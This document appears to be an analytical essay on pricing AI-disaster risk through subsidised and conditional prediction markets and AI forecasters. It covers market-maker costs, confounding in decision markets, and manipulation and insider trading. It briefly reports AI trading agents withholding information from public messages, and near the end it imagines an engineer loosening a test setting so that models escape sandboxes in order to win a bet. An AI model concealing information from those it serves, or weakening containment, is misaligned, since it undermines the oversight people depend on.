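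The logarithmic version, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, develops further, works like an exchange that sells Yes and No contracts. If it has sold *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts, the traders have paid it a total that depends on

*C*(*y*, *n*) = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

and anybody who buys more pays the increase in *C*. The current price of a Yes contract is

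e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

The sponsor chooses *b*, the liquidity parameter. The larger *b* is, the less a trade of a given size moves the price. If *b* is $250 and the price is 50 cents, 100 Yes contracts cost $54.97 and raise the price to 59.9 cents. The buyer makes $45.03 if the event happens and loses $54.97 if it doesn't.

A shorter formula gives the same result. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) puts it, a trader who changes the probabilities receives *b* times the logarithm of the new probability of whatever happens divided by the old one. Here that is 250 × ln(0.599/0.5), or $45, if the event happens. A trader who believes the probability is *t* and moves the price from *p* to *t* therefore expects to make

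*b* × [*t* × ln(*t*/*p*) + (1 − *t*) × ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. It is zero when *t* = *p* and positive otherwise, so a trader who doesn't mind risk expects to profit whenever they disagree with the price, and expects the most profit from moving it all the way to their own estimate. Gu and colleagues found that in ordinary markets, a forecaster with a better score than the market can still lose money by trading badly. In Hanson's market, a forecaster who moves the price to their own forecast expects to profit exactly when that forecast has a better expected logarithmic score than the price they found.

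Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, point out that the subsidy also lets the market escape Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade result, because the traders' gains come from the sponsor and rational traders can therefore all expect to profit. According to Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026), in *LOPMM*, the sponsor's loss is *b* times the natural logarithm of the winning outcome's closing price divided by its opening price. Since a price can't exceed $1, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln(1/opening price).

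### What it costs to correct a price of 1%

Suppose the developer opens such a market on its disaster at 1 cent, and the true probability is 0.1%. The developer wants to pay $10,000 to somebody who works this out and corrects the price, perhaps after weeks of study. The divergence between 0.1% and 1% is 0.00674, the figure used earlier to find how many resolved questions it takes to favour 0.1% over 1%, so *b* must be $10,000/0.00674, or about $1.5 million. The stakes must be very large to reward the better forecast because the payment depends on one outcome, which is very weak evidence of which probability was right.

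The table compares this with two other corrections that each earn a trader $10,000 on average.

| Correction | *b* | Most the trader can lose | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | $0.50 million | $0.11 million | $0.34 million |
| 1% to 0.1% | $1.48 million | $3.42 million | $6.83 million |
| 0.1% to 1% | $0.71 million | $6,400 | $4.91 million |

The sponsor loses the full $6.8 million only if the disaster happens and traders push the price to $1 before trading closes, as they would if the news broke by then. Nearly all of that money would go to people who read the news quickly. If trading closed with the price at 0.1% and the disaster happened afterward, the trader would owe the sponsor $3.4 million.

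The average cost is much lower than the worst case. If the true risk is 0.1% and trading continues until the outcome is clear, the sponsor loses about $21,700 on average, of which $10,000 goes to traders who correct the price and the rest to people who trade on later news. If the true risk is 1%, the average loss is about $83,000. This is Hanson's general limit on the expected cost when the opening price is right, which equals *b* times the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the opening probabilities. The developer can avoid paying for later news by closing the market on the day it decides and settling the contracts when the outcome is known. It would then pay only for price changes made in time to affect the decision.

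The trader's incentive is harder to fix. Hanson's design requires traders to deposit whatever they could lose. To move the price from 1% to 0.1%, a trader has to buy 3.4 million No contracts at an average of 99.6 cents, which ties up $3.4 million to make $13,400 if nothing goes wrong and $10,000 on average. That 0.3% return is far less than a savings account pays over a year. The sponsor can invest the deposit safely and pass on the interest, but it still has to find someone willing to risk $3.4 million for an average profit of $10,000. Raising *b* doesn't help, because it raises the deposit in the same proportion as the profit.

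Most people who know something about AI safety have far less money than that. According to *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015), a trader who moves the price only part of the way earns, on average, the divergence before the trade minus the divergence after it. Someone who can afford to lose $10,000 could move this price from 1% to 0.993%, for an average profit of about $90. In the market that opened at 50%, the same stake would move the price to 51%.

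The subsidy is better at paying for warnings. If the market opens at 0.1% and the true probability is 1%, a trader can correct the price by staking $6,400. They have a 99% chance of losing the stake and a 1% chance of winning $1.6 million, so their expected profit is about $10,000.

### What the information is worth

The developer can weigh these costs against what it would gain from a better probability. Suppose it thinks 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right. The average is 0.55%, just above its threshold, so without further information it delays and pays $50 million. If it knew which figure was right, it would still delay at 1%, but at 0.1% it would release the model and accept an expected loss of $10 million. Its average cost would fall to (50 + 10)/2 = $30 million, so the information is worth $20 million.

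*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) defines the value of information for any decision as the expected result of the best choice made with the information minus the expected result of the choice made without it. This value depends on what the developer already believes. If the developer is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, it will release the model, at an expected loss of $19 million. Full information would reduce that loss to $14 million, so the information is worth only $5 million.

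No source is perfect, so suppose one identifies the right figure a fraction *a* of the time, whichever figure that is, and the developer again starts with no preference between the two. If the source gives 1%, the developer delays, as it would have anyway. If the source gives 0.1% and the developer releases, the expected loss is 10*a* + 100(1 − *a*) million dollars, compared with a certain cost of 50 million for delaying. The source gives 0.1% half the time, so it is worth 45*a* − 25 million dollars. A source that is right 80% of the time is worth $11 million, and one that is right less than about 56% of the time is worth nothing.

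Each extra percentage point of reliability is therefore worth $450,000. Even the higher average cost of the subsidised market, $83,000, would be worth paying if the market raised the developer's reliability by a fifth of a percentage point over what an AI forecast provides. However, the subsidy might not attract any traders.

The trader also has to expect the research to be worthwhile before knowing what it will show. If the market opens at the developer's own average of 0.55%, a trader who studies the question will move the price to 0.1% half the time and to 1% the other half. For the trader to earn $10,000 on average, *b* must be about $4.7 million, and the sponsor could then lose $24 million, which is more than the information is worth. The expected cost is still small, so the developer should consider whether it could bear the worst case. A $24 million payout would add only about a quarter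 of one percent to the cost of a $10 billion disaster.

### Whether subsidised markets are more accurate

*Crowd Prediction Systems* reports the best test of automated market makers. During one season of a tournament run by the American intelligence agencies' research arm, the experimenters randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to trade on the same 147 questions, either with each other through an ordinary order book or with Hanson's market maker. The average Brier score was 0.211 for the automated market and 0.245 for the order book, a statistically significant difference of 14% (p = 0.024). These scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, so they are roughly twice what they would be on the scale used so far.

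The automated market's advantage in accuracy was largest on questions with few traders and early in a question's life. Shortly before a question resolved, the two markets were almost equally accurate. Hanson expected this pattern, because a lone trader with a good idea can always trade with a formula but may have to wait for another person to take the other side. But the link with the number of traders was weak (a correlation of 0.17), and the experimenters had not designed the test to measure it.

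The result doesn't show how much money the developer should spend. Participants traded with play money, so nobody had to pay for the market maker's losses, and the organisers gave gift certificates to people who made enough forecasts. Even the thinly traded questions were probably busier than a contract on an AI disaster would be, since the typical question had more than 70 traders. Even with real money, choosing *b* is "more art than science", according to Chen and Pennock.

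There is some evidence that money improves accuracy on questions that take longer to resolve. Schwarz selected 6,797 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that might be useful to somebody, leaving out categories such as sport and cryptocurrency. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. In shorter markets, there was no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. Busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so this doesn't prove that a sponsor could get the same accuracy by paying for trades.

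Thinly traded markets have missed important risks. In 2021 Kalshi opened weekly contracts on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, and each attracted about $8,000. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, a contract on German cases passing 35,000 in the last week of December traded at 3%, and it later paid out. One such miss could happen even if 3% was accurate, but Schwarz counts several. Schwarz also found no hospital system or health agency that had adopted the forecasts.

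On Manifold, a subsidy by itself has brought in little trading. One of its staff has said that a subsidy increases activity only if it makes the market one of the best opportunities on the site, and that paying to show a market to more people worked much better. For rare events, this may be because the trader's return stays at 0.3% when the subsidy is larger.

### Proposals for funded markets on AI

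Several people have nevertheless argued for large subsidies. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, by economists writing on the Empiricrafting newsletter, proposes that AI companies, large technology firms and philanthropists pay for markets on employment and wages in particular occupations, and on AI capabilities. It favours sponsorship, a feature Polymarket already has. The sponsor deposits money, and the exchange pays it to people who post offers close to the current price. Unlike Hanson's scheme, this rewards people for offering to trade, whether or not they know anything. Informed traders benefit indirectly because they have more people to trade against.

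According to the proposal, nobody knows how much sponsorship a market needs to become informative. A trader commented that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a busy market and a confident price without adding any information. A Metaculus employee suggested a cheaper alternative, a tournament on AI and jobs with a $35,000 prize pool and a team of paid professional forecasters.

The same proposal sets conditions for a good contract that the developer's contract would struggle to meet. A contract has to depend on something people can check, so the proposal rejects one on whether AI will have *caused* a company's sales to double, because nobody can observe the cause. A contract on a disaster caused by one model has the same problem. It could instead depend on a court ruling or an insurer's published estimate, but either would take a long time.

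*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes a more ambitious idea, 100 questions about AI on Polymarket with $1 million of liquidity each. The author, who runs a team that forecasts global risks, thinks this would help society but doubts that it is the most efficient way to spend $100 million, and would rather fund particular forecasting organisations. Not all of the money would be lost, since most of it stays in the market until traders win it.

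How much $1 million buys depends on the question. If the sponsor of a Hanson market can lose at most $1 million and the contract opens at 50%, *b* is about $1.4 million, and a trader can expect to earn $29,000 for correcting the price to 60%. If the contract opens at 1%, *b* is about $217,000, and the expected profit for correcting the price to 0.1% is $1,500. A fund that gave each question the same subsidy would therefore pay about twenty times as much for a modest correction to an uncertain question as for a tenfold correction to a question about an unlikely event.

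### AI forecasters as traders

An AI forecast of the same event costs a few dollars (the FutureSearch query cost $8) and needs no deposits. By the developer's own arithmetic, the forecast would be worth buying even if it were right only 60% of the time. Schwarz expects people will eventually ask chatbots for forecasts and ignore the markets, though his company sells AI forecasts. Whether or not he is right, the developer should buy the AI forecast first and then decide whether a market could improve on it.

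A market and an AI forecaster can work together. Hanson advises sponsors to open the market at their own best estimate, because that keeps the expected cost down. A developer can open it at the average of several AI forecasts. Traders then earn nothing by repeating those forecasts, and the subsidy pays only for changes to them. AI systems built by other people can trade too, and they are cheap to attract. If research costs an AI system $8, a *b* of about $1,200 is enough to cover that cost when the system corrects a price from 1% to 0.1%, and the sponsor can't lose more than about $5,500. The system would still have to deposit $2,700 to earn $8, so the sponsor would do better to give each system an account to trade with and pay its owner according to the results.

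In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether AI traders can pool what they know through a market price. Three AI systems each received private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question, then traded in turn through Hanson's market maker. In theory, the price should always have reached the right answer. In the two easier versions of the puzzle, the price in the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. In a harder version it gave 0.73. In the hardest, where each trader had to infer from the others' trades what they believed about everyone else's clues, it gave 0.5, no better than chance.

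The main experiment used 1,772 markets and mostly small models. Galanis repeated it in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. There, the smaller models had often been confidently wrong, while these three stayed near 50%. People have trouble with such puzzles too. Galanis cites a study of 664 experimental markets in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information.

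Letting the AI traders post messages made no difference, partly because they withheld information, as traders competing for profit have reason to do. In 99% of the markets, they wrote much less in public than in their private notes. A developer that runs all the AI systems itself can avoid this by asking them to share their evidence and then averaging their forecasts, which is simpler and cheaper than a market. Competition is worth paying for only when it brings in systems or people whose evidence the developer could not otherwise get. Grossman and Stiglitz's warning also applies. If all the entrants use the same few models and read the same public reports, the first to trade takes the profit and the others have no reason to stay.

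The people most worth attracting are outsiders who know of a danger that the AI forecasts have missed. Opening the market at a low AI forecast helps them because they need little money to raise the price. In the example, $6,400 is enough to raise it from 0.1% to 1% and change the developer's decision from release to delay. But a mistaken trader could do the same with the same amount, and anyone who wanted to push the price back down would have to risk $1.6 million for an average profit of about $4,800.

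## Forecasts of what a decision would change

The arguments for the market and for the AI forecaster both assume that the forecast answers the question the decision depends on. A developer deciding whether to delay a model's release needs to know the chance of a disaster if it releases the model now and the chance if it waits. An ordinary contract on the disaster blends the two probabilities, so even a perfectly accurate price would not show how a delay would change the risk.

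### Contracts with a refund

Hanson proposed a way to separate the two probabilities in a 1999 article called "Decision Markets". One contract pays $1 if a disaster follows an immediate release. If the developer delays instead, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money. Suppose a trader puts the chance of an immediate release at *s* and the chance of a disaster after it at *p*. Buying at price *q* earns them, on average,

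*s* × (*p* − *q*) + (1 − *s*) × 0,

which is zero when *q* = *p*, whatever *s* is. In the earlier example of a 1% risk, the ordinary contract was worth only 0.2 cents. The conditional one is worth 1 cent, which is the figure the developer wants.

A second contract covers a disaster after a delay, and the developer compares the two prices. Hanson would go further and base the decision on the prices alone, a system he calls futarchy when a government uses it. Hanania's *Futarchy*, an interview with Hanson, gives a smaller example, in which a company would run one market in its shares that counts only if the board fires the chief executive and another that counts only if it doesn't.

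The refund makes informed traders more expensive to attract. Without it, paying a trader $10,000 on average to correct a price from 1% to 0.1% takes a deposit of $3.4 million. If the release has only a one-in-five chance of going ahead, trades are refunded four times in five, so the stakes must be five times as large to give the trader the same average profit, and the deposit rises to about $17 million.

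### When delay looks dangerous

The conditional price can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose developers plan 10,000 releases, and unpublished tests show a warning sign in 1,000 of them. The developers delay most of those 1,000 and only a few of the rest. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Planned releases | Risk if released now | Risk if delayed | Released now (disasters) | Delayed (disasters) |
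|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 1,000 | 10% | 2% | 100 (10) | 900 (18) |
| No warning sign | 9,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8,000 (8) | 1,000 (1) |
| All | 10,000 | 1.09% | 0.29% | 8,100 (18) | 1,900 (19) |

Traders can't see the warning signs, so they give every release the same prices. Disasters follow 18 of the 8,100 immediate releases, which makes that contract worth 0.22 cents. They follow 19 of the 1,900 delays, which makes the other contract worth 1 cent. Delay would cut the average risk by almost three-quarters, from 1.09% to 0.29%, but these prices make it appear to raise the risk more than fourfold.

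Delays and disasters go together because the warning signs lead to both, a pattern epidemiologists call confounding. No trader has made a mistake, and checking the prices for consistency wouldn't expose the problem. Their average, weighted by how often each option occurs, is 0.37%, exactly the overall rate of disasters.

The developers in the table already do fairly well by acting on their own tests, with 37 disasters in all. If they followed the prices instead, they would see that 0.22% is below the 0.5% threshold, release everything immediately and expect 109 disasters.

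Critics of futarchy have made this argument since at least 2015, when Anders_H, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, described a hypothetical market on whether a nuclear strike would hit the United States if Hillary Clinton became president. In this example, whether Kim Jong-un still ruled North Korea affected both the election and the risk of a strike, so the price was not a useful guide to the effect of electing her. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gave the joking example of a market whose prices would show that the blog's readers are unusually charming and good-looking, even though reading it doesn't make anyone so.

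### What the repairs cost

Hanson has acknowledged the problem from the start and calls it decision selection bias. It arises when a decision depends on information that comes out after traders set the prices. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* constructs a case in which the bias reverses the market's advice about a chief executive, but finds that such reversals are rare across many other cases. The developer has more reason to worry, since its decision rests largely on tests that traders can't see.

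One fix is to let chance make some of the decisions. In a version Hanson published in 2006, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to choose. Traders price contracts that count only when the coin decides, because private information then has no influence on the choice. On the developer's figures, the resulting mistakes are affordable. If the risk is 1%, a forced release adds $50 million to the expected loss, but it happens only one time in 72, so the average cost is about $0.7 million. If the risk is 0.1%, a forced delay wastes $40 million, which averages about $0.6 million at the same odds.

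The commitment is much harder to make. A dice roll could require a board to release a model it believed to be dangerous, and the board would have to defend that in court if the release led to disaster. The exchange would also cancel the release contract 71 times in 72, so the $3.4 million deposit would have to rise to about $250 million.

Hanson has more recently suggested rejecting, at random, about 5% of the changes that the decision-maker would otherwise accept. This never forces a dangerous release, and it would cost a developer facing a 0.1% risk about $2 million on average. But Hanson expects it to correct only the estimate for leaving things as they are, which here means delay, so the price for release could still be wrong.

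A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether the contract would also have to count only the random rejections (here, delays), and the table suggests it would. If the developers delayed 5% of their 8,100 immediate releases at random, the price for delay would fall only from 1 cent to 0.85, because nearly all the disasters after a delay would still come from models with warning signs. A contract that counted only the random delays would trade at 0.12 cents. Comparing that with 0.22 cents for release correctly shows that delaying models the developers had already decided to release would gain little.

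Hanson's second fix is to give traders the decision-maker's information, either by publishing it or by letting insiders trade. Traders who knew that a model had a warning sign would price the release contract at 10 cents and the delay contract at 2 cents. If they knew it had no warning sign, they would price both at 0.1 cents. But publishing a detailed account of how a frontier model's safeguards fail would help attackers. AI companies have been trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and a decision-maker who trades can also push the price.

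The third repair is to read the prices over a short, announced period just before the decision. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey based on one of Dynomight's thought experiments. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone in the other coin's market. A day before the markets close, the organiser reveals which side coin B always lands on.

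Coin A was the better bet at the start, but people bid B far above it because they knew that if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. By the close, the prices were correct.

The prices can stay wrong to the end if nobody knows when the decision will come. In a variant by Dynomight, each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser flips a coin at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals B, so either event is equally likely to come first. As long as B has the higher price, the organiser flips it unless a reveal shows that it is the tails coin, which has a 20.5% chance of happening (0.5 × 0.41). B therefore gets flipped in 79.5% of all cases and lands heads in 59% of all cases, so its contract is worth 59/79.5, or about 74 cents. If the flip comes before any reveal, the higher price leads the organiser to flip the worse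 coin.

Hanson's answer is to hold a new market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as a third option. A frontier model release resembles Dynomight's variant, because test results keep arriving and the date keeps moving. Each new market would need its own traders and subsidy. The developer would also have to ignore anything it learned after the prices were set, which would be irresponsible if the model failed a test the night before the decision.

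### Warnings that cancel their own reward

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* observes that the critics' usual examples, such as trick coins, put the confounder outside the market, so Hanson can reply that the market should make the decision. Letting the market decide creates a different problem. Suppose the developer promises to delay if the release contract rises above 0.5 cents. The price is 0.3 cents, and a trader has good evidence that the risk is 1%. The trader can expect to more than double their money by buying until the price reaches 0.49 cents. If they push it past 0.5, the developer delays and the exchange refunds every trade. A trader who cares only about profit therefore stops buying below 0.5 cents, and the developer does not get the warning.

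Ordinary contracts are no better, since a trader whose warning prevents the disaster loses the whole stake. The developer could restore the reward by releasing some models despite the warning and paying much larger winnings in those cases, but it would then be running the risk it had just learned about. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, another of Dynomight's posts, accepts that there are ways to get causal answers from markets but describes them as painful.

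### Asking an AI forecaster the causal question

An AI forecaster has no trades to refund, and Astral Codex Ten suggests simply asking it the causal question, while admitting that nobody can grade the answer afterwards. The developer will see what follows from releasing the model or from delaying it, but not both.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute were unenthusiastic about relying on such a prompt, according to Alexander, but pointed out that a causal forecast can be built from conditional ones. The forecaster estimates the risk separately for each value of whatever might influence both the decision and the outcome, then averages using how common each value is. In the table, the risk of releasing now is

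10% × 10% + 90% × 0.1% = 1.09%,

which is the correct figure. Ten yes-or-no factors would need 1,024 separate estimates, too many for a person but cheap for an AI system. The method fails if the list omits something important. The developer has an unusual advantage here, because it knows what its own decision depends on and can supply the list. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

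FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without some condition, in a single run so that the two forecasts are consistent. For choices the user controls, FutureSearch recommends a separate tool that treats each option as an intervention.

A forecaster asked what a decision would change can instead report what usually accompanies that decision. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested time-series models that let users enter planned future values for a variable they control. When the data were sufficient to identify the effect of changing that variable, a simple regression recovered the whole difference in effect, while two leading models, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, recovered 75% and 34%. Bai could estimate the true effect fairly well from the models' internal states, so the models had the information but their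 forecasts did not make full use of it. These are not language models, so the result is only a warning about what may happen with language models.

The models on the Forecasting Research Institute's risk dashboard raise their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42 when they assume that AI abilities in six months will be at the 75th percentile of their own expectations. That would take a forecast of 0.47% to about 0.67%. A world with faster progress may also differ in investment, competition and regulation, so holding abilities down might not lower the risk by a similar factor.

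### Tests in worlds that can be replayed

About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a conditional question. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. A new benchmark is due within months.

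In a June 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues ran simulations in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold or making it a republic, and played on to see what happened. They reported that each of nine models forecast slightly better on average when the question mentioned the change, but they presented the exercise as a demonstration.

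In November, Lee and colleagues replayed eight paused Freeciv games many times, as they had with their simulated cities. They then told 24 models a true fact about what happened after the pause and asked them to revise their forecasts. This tests conditional forecasting, because nobody had intervened in the game. When the fact mattered appreciably, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. On average, the revised forecasts were no better than the originals, and only 7 of the 24 models improved.

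Most of the error in the models' revised forecasts was already in their original forecasts, before they were given the new fact. The revised forecasts had an average squared error of 0.119 against the true probability. A forecast equal to the true original probability, with no adjustment for the new fact, would have had an error of 0.015. No model did better than forecasting the average frequency of similar events in the other games, which had an error of 0.064.

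The models did better when they forecast the effects of an intervention with a textbook mechanism. Lee and colleagues asked how many people would catch a disease in simulated epidemics if a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 scored models beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. On the same epidemics without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. Nobody has comparable equations for how a safeguard changes attackers' behaviour.

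Researchers can also score causal forecasts against randomized experiments, which show what an intervention changed. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on 889 effects from 39 studies whose results came out after the models' training or knowledge cut-off. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, substantially better than predicting no effect or the average effect of the other studies. Its mean error was 0.093, so some misses were much larger.

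Nobody can randomise enough frontier releases to measure their effect on disasters. However, a developer could ask an AI forecaster how many more hired attackers would fail against a model with a new filter than against the same model without it, then randomly assign attackers to the two versions. This would test the forecaster's causal predictions about one step towards a disaster, but not about the damage that follows.

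### Reasons beside a bare number

Someone choosing a safeguard needs to know where the danger comes from. A contract could trade at 0.5 cents whether traders fear that thieves will steal the model's weights or that users will get past its filters, and a better filter addresses only the second danger. A developer could open a separate contract for each route, but each would need its own traders.

An AI forecaster can explain its reasoning along with its forecast. When FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance of halving respiratory infections, it listed the obstacles, including the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and people's reluctance to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. An organiser could respond to each obstacle differently. The models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard also submit a short rationale and their key sources, according to the institute's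 *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

Reasons also help the developer tell which question the forecaster answered. If the forecaster explains a high forecast for delay by saying that companies usually delay models that have failed tests, it has made the mistake in the table, and the developer can ask again. The developer can also ask again if the forecaster assumed a public release when the plan is to give access to only a few customers.

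The written reasons may not be what produced the number. Averaging and Platt scaling both come after the reasoning, so an explanation for 1% can accompany a final forecast of 0.1%. The developer can check by changing the description, for example by removing the new filter, and seeing whether the forecast changes. FutureSearch treats two nearly identical answers as a sign that the condition doesn't affect the outcome. But given the Freeciv results, the forecaster may have misjudged the size of the effect.

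## Manipulation, conflicts of interest and shared mistakes

Each argument for deference depends on nobody manipulating the forecast. That is a safe assumption for a contract on next month's rainfall, but less safe when a company's decision to release a model depends on the forecast, because the company, its rivals and its critics all have a stake in the number.

### Why Hanson welcomes manipulators

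In the Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that a real-money market should become more accurate when powerful people want to manipulate it. Someone who sells a contract worth 1 cent for 0.2 cents offers informed buyers an average fivefold return. That profit attracts informed traders, just as the chance to profit from gamblers does, so the manipulator in effect subsidizes informed trading.

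*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses a version of Kyle's model in which a manipulator wants the price near a target that other traders can only guess. The part of the target that traders expect has no effect, while the part they cannot predict acts like random trading and raises the profits of informed traders. An AI company's wishes would be easy to guess, so if the model applies, its trades would do little harm but would also do little to attract better-informed traders.

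### What happened when people tried it

Early laboratory experiments supported Hanson. In one, some traders earned a bonus for high prices, and the other traders took this into account. But Deck, Lin and Porter point out in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011) that those manipulators bore their own trading losses, so each had a reason to let the other manipulators pay to push up the price.

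Deck and colleagues tested manipulation under conditions that strongly favored it. In each round, an asset was worth either 100 or 0. Eight traders each received a private hint that was right two times in three, then traded for three minutes while a separate group of forecasters watched and bet on the outcome. In 16 of the 20 rounds of one session, a manipulator also took part, who knew the answer, held a third of the market's money and earned more when the forecasters did worse.

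The average price correlated at 0.69 and 0.59 with the best estimate from all eight hints in two sessions without manipulators, but at only 0.02 in the session with them. Forecasters new to the game tended to bet against the truth. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, so fear of losses would not have stopped them.

A rich and determined manipulator can therefore ruin a small market. But Hanson's mechanism is supposed to work by drawing in better-informed outsiders who profit from the manipulation, and none could join here because the same eight traders stayed throughout. The manipulators' knowledge of the answer probably helped them trade profitably, and there was only one session of each kind.

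In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) took 817 play-money markets on Manifold, where outsiders can join at any time, and chose at random whether to raise each price by 5 points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. The raised and lowered markets started 10 points apart. Other traders had narrowed the gap to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

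Traders corrected prices less in thin markets. Within a week, they undid 33% of the price change in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in markets with fewer. They undid 47% when the same question was also on Metaculus, which gave them another probability to compare with the price, and 23% when it wasn't, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.096). The experiment left out markets with fewer than ten traders, and its spending limit excluded many with prices near 0% or 100%. A new contract on one AI model could easily have both fewer than ten traders and a price near 0% or 100%.

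Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Moving a price by 4 points cost them $15.72 on average. Prices again moved only partly back during the six days they could observe. They suspect that a change of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because it costs more to undo and looks more like information.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a large trader with a mistaken view. The trader moved the price in proportion to their share of the market's money and the size of their mistake. The effect lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn. The paper also mentions the French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket. Trump won, so that trader may have been right, but no one could have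 told from the price movement alone whether the trader was right or mistaken.

### What a reassuring price would cost

Suppose a sponsor opens a contract on the developer's disaster at 1 cent, using Hanson's market maker with *b* set to $10,000, and the risk really is 1%. To push the price down to 0.1 cents, a manipulator has to buy about $23,000 of No contracts. They make $90 if there is no disaster and lose the $23,000 if there is one, so they lose $141 on average. But $23,000 is a lot of money by market standards, since half of the 435,672 settled markets on Polymarket had no more than $5,817 in total trading, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026).

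It is very little compared with what the company could gain. If the company would bear only $1 billion of the $10 billion in damage, a 1% risk costs it $10 million on average, while a delay costs it $50 million. A price that led a regulator or an insurer to allow the release would therefore be worth $40 million to the company.

The manipulator's average loss is the other traders' average gain, which gives them a reason to resist. A trader who pushes the price back up to 1 cent stakes $90 and expects to make $141. If the two sides moved the price back and forth once an hour for a week, the manipulator would tie up $3.9 million and lose about $24,000 on average. The other traders would expect to gain that $24,000, but they would have a 99% chance of losing the $15,000 they had staked. Hanson's mechanism therefore operates here, but it is too weak to deter a company with $40 million at stake,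 which needs the low price only on the day somebody looks at it.

Raising the price is far cheaper. A rival that wanted the developer to delay could move the price from 0.1 cents to 1 cent for $90.

*Manipulation and mistrust in prediction markets* (2022) describes an experiment in which managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were in the market, and merely suspecting manipulation led them to worse decisions. Someone who wanted the developer to ignore a warning might only need to spread a rumour that the price was rigged, without manipulating it.

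### Trading on inside knowledge

An insider who trades on a secret usually makes the price more accurate. Nechepurenko measures this as the share of a contract's total price movement that happens before the public news. If a contract opens at 10 cents, reaches 40 cents just before the news and pays $1, that share is 30/90, or a third. Anyone watching the price would have had some warning before the news.

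In January 2026, traders bought contracts on Venezuela and its leader, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before an American military operation there. On 23 April, prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, with using classified information about the operation to make about $409,881 on thirteen Polymarket trades. It was the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market.

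The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked for similar patterns among 66,425 large bets on unlikely outcomes (at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less). These bets won 14% of the time overall and 52% of the time in markets on military and defence matters. Such wins do not prove inside knowledge, because the public can also misjudge an event, as many people did with Trump's victory in 2024. But the Collective expects the most insider trading where a small group decides on behalf of an institution, because many staff then know the plan. An AI company preparing a release is in that position.

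For the developer, better accuracy comes with worse incentives. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University found unusual trading in bitcoin as Polymarket's five-minute contracts on its price settled. The researchers interpret this as traders moving the price to win their bets. Few people could cause a $10 billion disaster, and those who could might make more by betting against the company's shares. Smaller events are easier to arrange. If a contract counted how often models break out of their test environments, an engineer could win a bet on it by leaving one setting too loose.

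A contract can also give somebody a financial reason to keep quiet. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the developer reports a breach before July. A breach happens on 24 June, nobody outside the company knows, and a Yes contract still costs 20 cents. A manager who buys 10,000 No contracts for $8,000 and holds the report back until 1 July makes $2,000.

Banning employees from trading removes these temptations, along with much of the information the developer wants from a market. Chen and colleagues found a small-scale version of this problem in Manifold's markets on people's own goals. The person whose goal it was accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events. Other traders pushed prices on personal goals too high within a day, even when the person with the goal never traded. Outsiders who know an AI company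 mainly through its stated plans could likewise be too optimistic about its safeguards, even if nobody manipulates the market.

### Bending an AI forecast

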